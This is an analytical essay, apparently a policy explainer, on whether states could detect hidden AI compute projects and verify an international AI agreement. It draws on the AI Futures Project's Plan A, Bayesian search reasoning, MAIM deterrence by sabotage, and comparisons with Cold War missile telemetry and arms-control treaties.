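Electricity use is another clue. One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100e. At the efficiency of Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre, that much compute would need about 410 MW of IT power, nearly two thirds of what Epoch AI estimates for Fairwater. Chips made in 2029 should need less, but the project would still use as much electricity as a large factory. It would also need specialists, and any of them might reveal it. The AI Futures Project hopes that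 lie detectors and audits that check an AI system without revealing its secrets will eventually help, but it lists both as technologies that still need work.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden, but Hamamoto reads the main text as leaving no more than about 1% hidden. Alexander may have been rounding the upper end of the project's own estimate of what China could hide.

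### An estimate of what China could hide

That estimate comes from the scenario's supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes in the comments on the AI Futures Project's follow-up post. It assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. The range is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true figure.

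The estimate comes from a model built on the forecasters' judgement. Nobody has data on how often states succeed in hiding AI data centres. The project calls the work its current best guess and says team members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

The scenario has about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million, before adjusting for the chance that the United States discovers the project after it starts.

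Chip smuggling gives a rough check on these numbers. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world's stock, more than twice the top of the range for a hidden project. Both figures could be right, because many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres that China could declare. In the scenario, the world's stock also grows about ninefold by 2029, which would reduce the same 660,000 to 0.3%. But the low end of the range looks optimistic, because it would require China to hide fewer chips in total than smugglers brought in during 2024 and 2025, even on Epoch's lowest estimate.

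The word "unambiguous" also excludes many cases. If a defector's account and a suspicious building left American officials fairly sure that China was cheating but unable to prove it, the estimate would count that project as undetected.

The AI Futures Project expects a hidden project with 1% of the world's compute to progress slowly. It estimates that cutting research compute tenfold makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of its rival's compute would be about 36 times slower (6 × 6), with a range of 12 to 64. Even at the low end of that range, work that took the rival a year would take the hidden project about 12 years. This fits the claim in *Introducing Plan A* that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to give China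 a decisive advantage.

Nobody has tested whether the relation holds over such a wide range, and it covers only the progress a hidden project makes on its own. A spy who stole a leading model's weights could save the project years of work, and distillation could save some too. The scenario also requires most research to be public, so the hidden project would get new algorithms when everyone else did. To address this, the plan lets legal projects improve mainly by using more chips, which a hidden project cannot copy. Counting chips therefore limits how fast a hidden project could advance only if laboratories can also protect their weights, and the plan lists as an open question whether anyone will be able to tell early on that they can.

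### What finding nothing proves

Suppose the United States searches for a hidden project and finds nothing. How much this should reassure it depends on how likely the search was to find a real one. If *p* is the probability of a hidden project before the search and *d* is the chance of detecting one that exists, then:

**probability after finding nothing = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)**

If the starting probability of a hidden project is 20% and a search has an 80% chance of detecting one, the probability after a search finds nothing is 0.04/0.84, or about 5%. With a 30% chance of detection, it is 0.14/0.94, or about 15%, not much below the starting 20%. The formula assumes that searches produce no false positives.

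| Probability before the search | 30% chance of detection | 80% chance of detection | 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 5% |

Two officials can agree that a search found nothing and still disagree about how likely it is that a hidden project exists, because one trusts the searchers more. An official who thinks the chance of detecting an existing project is equally likely to be 30% or 80% should use the average, 55%, and would then put the probability that a hidden project exists at 10%.

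Several methods together can detect a project much more reliably than one. If chip records, satellite images and informants each had a 30% chance of exposing a project, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Finding nothing would then lower the probability that a project exists from 20% to 8%. But the methods often depend on each other. Analysts may look closely at a building only after an informant has mentioned it, and if the images never work without such a tip, they don't raise the chance of detection.

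The same problem affects searches repeated over several years. If five yearly searches each had an independent 30% chance of finding a hidden project, and all found nothing, the probability that one exists would fall from 20% to 4%. But if the first search missed the project because it left out the right province, and later searches covered the same provinces, the probability would stay near 15% however many there were.

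No one knows the chance of detecting a hidden AI project. The Federation of American Scientists has doubts about whether analysts can find data centres from satellite images without a lead, which suggests that the chance is low with images alone. Governments could get a better estimate by asking their analysts to find domestic data centres without being told the locations, and counting how many they miss. That estimate would probably be too high for a rival's territory, where the owner may be trying to deceive them.

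In 2002, American analysts attributed failed searches in Iraq to concealment, in effect setting *d*, the chance that a search would find a program that exists, at zero. A government that wants to preserve an agreement is tempted to make the opposite assumption, that its inspectors would have found any significant violation.

### Which checks survive the end of inspections

Under an agreement, inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres are doing only what the rules allow, and somebody would have to make sure there are no undeclared ones. Most recent technical proposals address the first task.

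Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and track chips to verify that everyone complies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, some of them with hardware that already exists. According to the paper, checks on work inside data centres could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One version of these checks needs special monitoring hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have verified and trust to run confidential checks.

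In such checks, Lawfare explains, one country runs an agreed program on its own private data. The other sees only the result, but can be certain that the right program ran on the right data. For example, the program could search a laboratory's training records for any run above the legal limit and report only "yes" or "no".

These systems are at an early stage. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres. It is a working draft, shared in the hope that specialists will point out its mistakes. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* notes that, by Plan A's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule, yet the scenario has the whole system running in about three years.

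Money is probably not the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, say the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and each new data centre would cost 0.1% to 1% more. Big technology companies spend far more on data centres every year than the initial hardware would cost.

Agreements also end, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, rates the breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more neglected risk than a covert project. Friedman reports that the scenario's authors see a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The table shows what an observer would probably keep if the deal ended.

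| Method | Under the agreement | After inspections end |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Buyers and sellers declare large deals | Old records remain, but only foreign suppliers still report new sales |
| Inspectors | Count the chips in each data centre | Their last count becomes an ageing baseline |
| Monitoring hardware | Shows whether chips are training a model | The owner can disconnect it |
| Trusted data centre | Runs confidential checks | Receives no new data |
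| Satellite images | Help find undeclared sites | Continue, but the owner may start hiding things from them |
| Informants | Can use a protected official channel | Have to contact a foreign government at their own risk |
| Interception and hacking | Continue as before | Continue as before |

The most precise methods need the owner's cooperation, so the observer loses them first if that cooperation ends. If a rival later let the monitoring hardware back in, inspectors would not know what the chips had done while it was gone. The IAEA had the same kind of problem with its cameras in Iran.

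The baseline would also go out of date quickly. Suppose a rival has 40 million H100e when inspections end and its own factories add 3% a month, or 1.2 million H100e that nobody outside has counted. In less than six weeks, the uncounted chips would exceed the 1.5 million H100e in the median estimate for a hidden project.

The 40 million chips that inspectors had counted would be a more urgent problem. They were safe under the agreement because monitors could see how the chips were being used. Once the monitors left, the rival could use them all for training without hiding any buildings, and satellite images could not distinguish training from serving customers. The forecaster Tom Davidson, whose criticism the AI Futures Project cites, calls such restrained compute "dry tinder". The AI Futures Project accepts that a plan with fewer chips might be easier to enforce, though that plan would also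 give up the legal projects' main advantage over a hidden one.

Plan A would reduce the risk from new chips by making them easy to destroy. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side would hold switches that could disable the other's new hardware if the deal failed. Hamamoto adds that China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily reach them. An observer would then need to know much less about what the chips were doing, if the switches worked and the governments were willing to use them.

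### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, argued that states could restrain each other without a treaty. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that succeeded in building and controlling a far superior AI could threaten the survival of its rivals. A state that built one and lost control of it would endanger everybody.
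2. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop any project that comes close, whichever of the two outcomes they expect.
3. They have the means to do so, from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres.
4. Each state knows this, so none will try to race ahead.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the world is already approaching this situation. Their conclusion also depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time to stop it. Otherwise, a government could hope to finish before anyone reacted, and the threat of sabotage would not deter it.

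AI Frontiers challenged this premise in the article that used DeepSeek's R1 to argue that chips are a poor guide to progress. A state that watched only the largest data centres might miss a project that had found a more efficient method, or mistake an ordinary expansion for a race to superintelligence, and even accurate information could arrive too late.

Timing is a greater worry if AI speeds up AI research. In Plan A's description of an unrestrained race, which Hamamoto summarises, software research is 25 times faster than today by the middle of 2030 and 2,000 times faster by the end of that year. Even at the mid-2030 speed, if an intelligence report took three months to collect and check, the laboratory it described would meanwhile have done research that would take more than six years at today's pace. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October 2026 and announced it 22 days later. At 25 times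 today's speed, a delay of that length would hide about a year and a half of progress.

These speeds are guesses, and many people doubt that research will accelerate so much. But that doubt is a weak defense of MAIM, because the proposal matters most if AI progress becomes very fast, which is also when observers are least likely to keep up.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect espionage to come before any sabotage. A project able to reach superintelligence would probably involve huge data centres and a large staff, which would give spies and hackers many ways in. They also want states to make their data centres more transparent, including through inspections, so that rivals do not mistake ordinary work for a dangerous project.

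The argument about espionage is a fair answer to critics who assume that states can only count chips. A spy inside a laboratory, or a hacker reading its internal messages, could report that a new method worked before any building changed. But a state needs luck to have such a source, and may lose it at the worst moment. Inspections would be better, but they require the cooperation that MAIM is supposed to do without. If relations became bad enough for a state to consider sabotage, its rival would probably already have expelled its inspectors.

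Defenders can also point out that deterrence doesn't need perfect observation. A government planning a secret race would not know whether its rivals had a spy in the laboratory, and even a 30% chance of losing its data centres might deter it. The threat works best against a cautious government that thinks it can safely wait, and much less well against one that believes its rival is about to win.

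### False alarms and missed projects

A state with imperfect information can make two mistakes. It can attack a project that was harmless, or do nothing about one that was dangerous. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed project, and *p* the probability that the project is real. If an attack always works, attacking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and waiting has an expected cost of *pM*. Attacking is then the cheaper choice when:

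***p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)**

If attacking over a project that doesn't exist is as bad as missing a real one, the state should attack only when the project is more likely than not to be real. If missing a real project is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 9%, and if it is a hundred times as bad, to 1%.

MAIM's first premise implies that missing a project would be extremely harmful, so the formula sets a low threshold for attacking. Suppose an observer initially sees a 20% chance of a hidden project, and a good search that finds nothing lowers it to 5%. If the threshold is 1%, then under the formula the observer should still attack, despite having found nothing. Only a search with at least a 96% chance of detecting a real project would bring the probability below the threshold.

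The formula leaves out several reasons not to attack. An attack may fail, and the other side may retaliate whether or not it was cheating. If an attack does harm *F* in either case and works only half the time, the threshold for a missed project ten times as harmful as *F* rises from 9% to 20%. A false alarm between nuclear powers could also start a war, in which case *F* might be as large as *M*. The victim would also learn to hide its data centres better, and would probably find out how the attacker had got in.

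Alarms are also less trustworthy than they seem when dangerous projects are rare. Suppose a warning system flags 80% of dangerous projects and 5% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 16. If only 2% of the projects it monitors are dangerous, a flagged project has about a 25% chance of being dangerous, so about three out of four alarms are false.

Friedman makes a related criticism of Plan A's vulnerable data centres. Submarines deter an attack partly because an enemy cannot destroy them first, so their owner can wait for better information. If a rival could seize the computers within days, the other side would be under pressure to act first and might destroy them because of a false alarm. As the plan's defenders can reply, a mistake would do far less direct damage than a nuclear one, because the plan puts machines at risk instead of cities. It is less certain that what the two governments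 did next would also be less damaging.

Quiet sabotage that only slows a training run would make a mistake less harmful, but it could be hard to distinguish from the ordinary failures that are common in large runs. A laboratory that expected sabotage might blame a rival for a software bug, and a rival that had sabotaged a run could not be sure the victim had taken it as a warning.

States also have options short of an attack. Friedman recommends starting with crisis hotlines, advance notice of certain activities, and limited visits to declared civilian sites. Asking a rival to explain a new building does almost no harm if the suspicion is wrong, so it is reasonable even when the suspicion has only a 5% chance of being right, though an attack would be reckless at those odds. The rival may lie, but refusing a visit would be some evidence of a hidden project if it had let inspectors into similar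 buildings before.

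## What a missile test reveals and what AI development reveals

During the Cold War, governments could detect a rival's new long-range missiles because a country can't rely on such a missile until it has flown it many times, and foreign sensors can follow the flights. An AI developer can test a new model without giving any sign outside the building. However, AI developers publish research and sell access to their products, which the makers of nuclear missiles did not do.

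### What analysts learned from a missile's radio signals

During a test flight, instruments on the missile measure its acceleration, pressures and fuel flow, and a transmitter radios these readings, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. Anyone in range with a suitable antenna can record them. *Telemetry Analysis*, by the CIA analyst David Brandwein, explains how American analysts used Soviet telemetry despite two handicaps. Their antennas usually received the signal only while the missile was above the horizon. They also had no key showing which channel carried which measurement or how to convert the readings into ordinary units.

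The most useful measurement was acceleration. If an engine pushes steadily and burns propellant at a constant rate, the missile gets lighter and its acceleration rises along a predictable curve:

***a* × (K₁ − *t*) = K₂**

Here *a* is the acceleration and *t* is the time since ignition. K₁ is the starting weight divided by the rate at which the engine burns propellant, or the time the missile would take to burn its whole weight. K₂ is the thrust divided by the same rate, which measures the engine's efficiency. A channel that follows this curve probably carries the acceleration. If a second channel shows the same small bumps without the curve, it may carry the engine pressure, because thrust depends on pressure.

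In Brandwein's example, a missile's second stage burns for 145 seconds. If its acceleration curve continued past shutdown, the acceleration would become infinite 58 seconds later, when no weight would be left. Since the weight falls at a constant rate, the weight remaining at shutdown is 58/145, or 40%, of the weight of propellant burned. If the stage burned 10 tonnes of propellant, the payload and the empty stage together weigh 4 tonnes, so the payload must weigh less than 4 tonnes.

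Analysts needed the size of the tanks to turn such ratios into tonnes. Propellant sloshes at a rate that depends on the tank's diameter and the missile's acceleration, so analysts could infer the diameter from the other two. The long pipe from the upper tank vibrates like an organ pipe, at a pitch that depends on its length, so the pitch gave them the length of the pipe and therefore of the lower tank. They could then calculate the rate of propellant use from the size of the tanks and the burning time, and multiply it by K₁ to get the weight and by K₂ to get the thrust.

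Brandwein warned that one mistake leads to others. A tank's volume depends on the square of its diameter, so a 10% overestimate of the diameter makes the estimated weight and thrust 21% too high.

Telemetry and radar could also show how a missile released its warheads. A missile with several warheads carries them on a small final stage, which aims and releases one, then turns towards the next target. According to the Federation of American Scientists' text of SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty counted each of these manoeuvres as a release even if the missile released nothing. A country therefore could not practise an eleventh release with a missile type limited to ten warheads.

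### How the United States lost its posts in Iran

Starting in the late 1950s, the CIA listened to Soviet missile tests from northern Iran, at first using the Shah's hunting palace. A second site, which opened in 1964, was much closer to the test range at Tyuratam than other American stations, according to The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether*. When the United States closed a station in Pakistan around 1970, the Iranian sites took over part of its work. The Iranian revolution forced the CIA to abandon both Iranian sites in 1979.

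Negotiators were then finishing SALT II, which would allow each side only one new type of ICBM. Changing a key characteristic of an existing missile by more than 5% would make it a new type, as Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979) explained. The Iranian posts had helped measure such characteristics, including length, diameter and launch weight.

Defence Secretary Harold Brown estimated that the United States would need about a year to regain enough capability to verify the treaty, and until 1983 or 1984 to regain its full capability. In a statement in The New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979), he argued that each new Soviet missile would need about 20 test flights, so American sensors could miss some and still cover the programme. If the remaining sensors had an independent 30% chance of detecting each flight, they would miss all 20 in only about one in 1,250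 programmes.

That argument works well for detecting a new missile but less well for measuring one. The Iranian posts could follow the early part of a flight, which was below the horizon for more distant stations. If the remaining sensors missed the same part every time, analysts would learn little more about the first stage from 20 flights than from one.

Senator John Glenn doubted that the United States could monitor the tests well enough without the posts. In response, the Carter administration released secret data showing that the country had tracked a giant Soviet missile from Tyuratam to the Kamchatka Peninsula without them, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears*. The data proved that the United States could follow a flight, but didn't prove that it could detect a 5% change in weight. Such measurements had been slow even with the posts. *Analysis and Compliance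 Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critique of the treaty, says that American analysts took about two years to estimate the size of the Soviet SS-19 confidently enough to question Moscow about it.

Aircraft and ships in the Pacific could still watch warheads coming down near Kamchatka. China filled part of the gap near the launch sites. NPR Illinois' *Shared secrets* (2022) reports that the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping secretly visited CIA headquarters at night in early 1979 and agreed to host listening stations near the Soviet border. U.S. News & World Report's *Spying on Russia, with China's Help* (1981) traces the deal to an offer Deng made to visiting senators that April, but *Shared secrets* reports that the senators' visit only confirmed it.

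The United States supplied the equipment, Chinese technicians ran the stations, and both countries shared the results. The CIA's director went to inspect the stations at the end of 1980, about 20 months after Brown's estimate. The United States could replace the Iranian posts because a missile that flies thousands of kilometres can be tracked from several countries.

### Encryption and the exchange of tapes

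A state can also defeat eavesdroppers by encrypting its telemetry. SALT II allowed encryption except where it impeded verification. An American official quoted in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* said that an ICBM test used about 50 channels, and that the United States could not be certain that an encrypted channel had nothing to do with the treaty. Losing the fuel-flow data alone would make it hard to calculate the missile's range, launch weight and throw-weight, which is roughly the weight of the warheads and associated equipment it can deliver.

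A participant in the negotiations called the rule a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. To complain, the United States would have had to name the channels it needed, which would have helped Moscow work out what American analysts could do with them.

The Senate never approved SALT II, though both governments said they would observe it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, President Reagan abandoned it in 1986, citing Soviet encryption and a second new missile, the SS-25. *Violating SALT*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, claims that the Soviets encrypted more than 90% of the SS-25's test data. Moscow said the missile was a permitted modification of an older one, a dispute the encrypted data could have helped settle.

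START I, signed in 1991, required each side to take measurements during every test flight, broadcast them without encryption (with limited exceptions), and give the other side tapes, acceleration profiles and data for interpreting them, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. The telemetry protocol gave each side 65 days to provide the tapes, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

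These exchanges largely removed both of Brandwein's handicaps. The recipient got help reading the channels, and the tapes covered parts of the flight that its own antennas had missed. The recipient could also compare the tapes with its own recordings, so falsifying a tape was risky.

### What the United States and Russia can still see

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. It did not limit throw-weight, so verification depended less on telemetry. A Daily Signal article critical of the treaty complained that the two sides had agreed to only one telemetry exchange a year and that Russia could encrypt telemetry from tests for which it did not provide tapes.

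On-site inspections mattered more. The two sides carried out 18 a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year without verification, but the two governments reached no agreement. In Meduza's *The last nuclear guardrail falls this week* (2026), the nuclear policy expert Pavel Podvig said the treaty's value lay in its inspections, data exchanges and notifications rather than in its limits.

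*After New START* (2026) says American officials reported that Russia stayed below the limits until the treaty ended. Each side can still count the other's silos, bombers and submarines in port by satellite, but satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries under its nose cone. Inspectors used to check that number. If 100 missiles carried four warheads each at the last inspection but had room for ten, the force could have grown from 400 warheads to 1,000 without looking different from space.

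The two sides are also no longer bound by their promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means, and either can now encrypt the telemetry from every missile test.

### Missiles and AI compared

| Question | Missile force | AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Silos and flight tests are visible | Large data centres are visible, but a model is not until someone releases or uses it |
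| How many? | Satellites can count most launchers, but not warheads | Chips can be estimated, but copies of a model can't be counted |
| How well does it perform? | Flight tests show much of it, especially without encryption | Outsiders can test released models directly, but not unreleased ones |
| Is it in use? | Bases and submarine patrols give good evidence | Products and tenders give some evidence, but software can run on existing computers |
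| What is it for? | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| How fast can it change? | About a decade and 20 to 30 test flights for a new missile, in Brown's estimate | Weeks or months, sometimes without new hardware |

A training log, which records how a model's errors fall as it learns, is the nearest thing in AI to telemetry. A missile has to radio its measurements because it flies away from its makers, but a training log can stay on the laboratory's network. A developer can also run thousands of tests on a model inside one building.

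Performance can also change too quickly for Brown's argument about repeated tests to apply. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 improved on a two-month-old model through further training alone. An observer counting new buildings or chip purchases could have missed that improvement.

Estimating a rival's AI capabilities is also difficult because models are easy to copy. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which would take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A one-gigabit internet connection could transmit a copy in about an hour and a half. Building a second missile, by contrast, takes about as much work as building the first. But each running copy of a model needs chips, so the number of chips still limits how much work the copies can do.

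Missiles are also unusually easy weapons to observe. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) notes that a country may not need to test a nuclear warhead before adding it to its stockpile, depending on the design. Lasers were hard to assess too. The Space Review's *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop* describes a telescope that the CIA installed in Iran to measure Soviet lasers but abandoned before it worked. American officials believed one laser site in Kazakhstan could threaten satellites, but a delegation that visited in 1989 found a relatively weak system.

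In other ways, AI is easier to observe than missiles were. Outsiders can test a Chinese model they have downloaded, whereas no American could fire a Soviet ICBM to see how well it worked. AI companies also recruit publicly, and their researchers describe new methods in papers. Most of the best chips come from a few suppliers, above all Nvidia and TSMC, whose records would show much of what a laboratory had bought legally.

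### Monitoring that reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), asked why states seldom agree to limit weapons even though arms races are expensive. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Two rivals could both gain by arming less, but only if each could be confident that the other was complying.
2. They therefore need monitoring that would expose serious cheating.
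3. The same monitoring can also reveal information that would help a rival attack or gain an advantage.
4. A state will refuse monitoring if this danger outweighs what it gains from the agreement.
5. If every method good enough to catch cheating is also too dangerous to accept, the rivals can't make a deal.

One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War. The argument also fits Iran's fear that inspectors who locate its uranium would help someone bomb it. The superpowers could accept more openness because neither expected to destroy all the other's submarines and missiles in a first strike, even if it knew where they were based.

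The third premise is partly stronger for AI. An inspector can't leave with a missile, but could copy a model's weights and so have the model itself. A new training method might be short enough to write on one page. A laboratory would therefore have good reason to keep a rival's inspectors away from its code even if it wasn't cheating.

The premise is weaker for buildings and chips. Satellites already reveal where most large data centres are, so declaring their locations would disclose little. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker argues that inspections of AI chips could become as manageable as nuclear inspections if developers created ways to check the hardware without exposing data or software. Checks that return only "yes" or "no" would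 weaken Coe and Vaynman's fifth premise, if engineers can make them work.

Baker also recommends starting with a limited system, since all the strongest nuclear systems followed weaker ones. He finds no known major failures in the strongest systems, but this is only limited reassurance because they faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

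### Telling civilian from military use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the premise that almost every military technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why states manage to control some technologies and not others. It also assumes that inspectors need closer access to detect cheating when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and that closer access exposes more commercial and military secrets when a technology is spread widely through the economy and the armed forces. The paper concludes that agreement is hardest when both conditions hold, because a state must either accept monitoring that is too weak or reveal too much.

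AI seems to meet both conditions. The same chips can train a chatbot or a military model, and a model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an attacker. If a treaty banned military uses of AI, inspectors would have to examine what people asked the models, at ordinary companies as well as on army bases.

A treaty could avoid some of this difficulty by limiting the size of training runs. Inspectors would only have to tell large runs from small ones, without deciding whether a run was civilian or military. However, the limit would also restrict valuable civilian work.

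States have also agreed to make some technologies easier to tell apart. SALT II required some aircraft to have "functionally related observable differences" from otherwise similar bombers. These were visible features that affected whether an aircraft could perform a bomber's mission, so repainting a plane was not enough.

A rough AI equivalent would be a data centre whose chips have only slow connections to each other. It could run models for customers but would be poor at large-scale pre-training. Inspectors would have to go inside to check the connections, because a satellite could not. The limit on training would also be incomplete, because reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to generate answers, which such a data centre could do well.

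### When states reveal a capability

Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), examined military capabilities that work best when the other side doesn't know about them. Their reasoning has four main steps:

1. A secret capability can't deter or impress a rival that doesn't know it exists.
2. Revealing it allows the rival to look for a countermeasure.
3. The loss is greater if the rival can counter it easily and the owner has nothing to replace it.
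4. States should therefore tend to hide capabilities that are fragile and hard to replace, and be more willing to reveal the others.

The same reasoning applies to intercepted telemetry. Boasting about the intercepts could have encouraged the Soviets to encrypt more, but complete secrecy also had a drawback. A top-secret American paper from 1977, since released by the National Reconnaissance Office, argues that successful verification depended partly on the Soviets believing that American reconnaissance worked. When the Carter administration released its tracking data in 1979, it gave up some secrecy to win support for the treaty.

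Publicity can also force the choice. In 2021 private researchers found more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg suggest in Good Authority that American officials probably already knew about them but kept quiet to protect their sources or avoid public pressure for a confrontation. Some analysts also speculated that China wanted observers to see the silos but not know which ones held missiles.

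A software flaw newly discovered by an AI model is a fragile capability, because the maintainers can fix it once they know about it. A state therefore has a strong reason to hide the flaws its model finds. General skill at mathematics or programming is much less fragile, since a rival can't negate it just by learning that it exists. Green and Long's reasoning therefore suggests that outsiders will know more about a country's general AI ability than about the cyber weapons the country has built with it.

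The reasoning fits companies less well than states. OpenAI and DeepSeek reveal capabilities mainly to attract customers, researchers and investors, even when this helps competitors catch up. A government that took control of its leading laboratories could change those incentives quickly, so if a laboratory stopped publishing, that would be some evidence that the government had taken control.

### Is AI really harder to observe than nuclear forces?

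AI Frontiers' objection to deterrence by sabotage depends on AI being hard to observe. The comparison with missiles supports this view for unreleased models. A rival can observe a missile's test flight even if the telemetry is encrypted, but a laboratory can test a model without outsiders seeing how well it performs.

The best counterevidence is the physical size of advanced AI projects. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium would fill only about 23 litres as metal, and inspectors have been unable to confirm its location since June 2025. A hidden AI project with 1.5 million H100 equivalents, the median in the AI Futures Project's discussion, would need more than 1,200 MW of IT power at the efficiency of Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site. Newer chips would need less electricity, and China could spread them over many buildings, but the project would still be much harder to hide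 than a few containers of uranium.

Nuclear monitoring has also failed badly, in Iraq before 1991 and during the missile gap. By contrast, most of the 2026 estimates of how far the Chinese models lagged were within six months of each other. This comparison is a little unfair to nuclear intelligence, because satellites later made missile counts much more accurate, and the AI estimates cover only models that developers chose to release.

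The claim is therefore too broad. Large computing projects are easier to find than small stores of nuclear material, and released models are easier to test than a rival's missiles. But the most important fact about a missile force was often its number of launchers, which analysts could count in satellite images without the owner's help. For AI, the most important fact is usually what the best models can do, and outsiders can assess that well only while developers keep releasing them.
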